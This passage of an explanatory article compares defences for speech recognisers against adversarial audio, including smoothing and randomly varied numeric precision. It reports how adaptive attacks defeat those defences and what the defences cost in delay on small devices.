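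These results need independent confirmation because they come from a September 2026 preprint that promotes the winning method, and they concern dialogue rather than transcription. A separate version with 1,000 noisy runs per decision has a guarantee, but the guarantee applies to the model's internal values. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimate that it covers only perturbations about 26 dB quieter than those in the table.

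### Changing the precision instead of the audio

Precision-varying prediction, which Pizarro and colleagues proposed in 2026, randomly selects a 32-bit number format or one of two 16-bit formats for the recogniser's calculations on each recording. The formats round numbers differently, which hardly affects the recognition of ordinary speech but can disrupt a perturbation that an attacker has tuned to one of them.

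Word error rate on clean speech barely changed for most of the recognisers, though one model's rose from 2.9% to 3.8%. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack computed for a single format, the recognisers still output the attacker's exact sentence in 34% to 73% of English trials, depending on the model. A format chosen at random from three matches the one the attacker used about a third of the time, so an attacker who can repeat the recording will usually succeed soon.

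An adaptive attacker computed one perturbation for all three formats and succeeded every time. On three German recognisers, this perturbation was only 1 to 2.4 dB louder than one made for a single format. Three formats are few enough to include in every step of an attack, whereas Gaussian noise is different each time.

Comparing the transcripts from all three formats can also reveal an attack, but the adaptive attack reduced this detector to chance. When Pizarro and colleagues added a measure of the recogniser's uncertainty in each format, the detector still did no better than chance, but evading it required perturbations at −0.5 to 3.6 dB, which anyone listening would notice.

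### The delay on a small device

Noise training adds no computation at recognition time, while smoothing multiplies the computation by the number of runs per clip. Suppose a cheap device needs 10 milliseconds to classify a clip once. Voting over 16 runs would take 0.16 seconds, and the 10,100 runs per clip that Park and colleagues used would take 101 seconds. With 16 runs, a keyword spotter that classifies audio ten times a second would need 1.6 seconds of computation for every second of audio.

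Using few runs also weakens the protection. The theorem applies to the answer that would win a vote over unlimited noisy runs, and near the edge of the radius the correct word's probability on each run may be barely above one half. A vote of 16 runs can then be wrong almost half the time. Engineers can certify a set of test clips in advance on a large computer, but this doesn't guarantee the answer to a new clip on the device.

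Olivier and Raj's defence added little delay because their graphics card could process 16 noisy copies of a sentence at once. The running time of ROVER, which combines the transcripts by voting, grows faster than the number of transcripts, and they considered using more than 50 transcripts impractical.

Random precision needs only one run. The detector that compares three number formats took 0.08 seconds per recording, while an older method that searches for the amount of noise needed to change a transcript took 7.36 seconds. Pizarro and colleagues measured both on a data-centre graphics card with 48 GB of memory. A small device whose chip supports only one number format couldn't vary precision.
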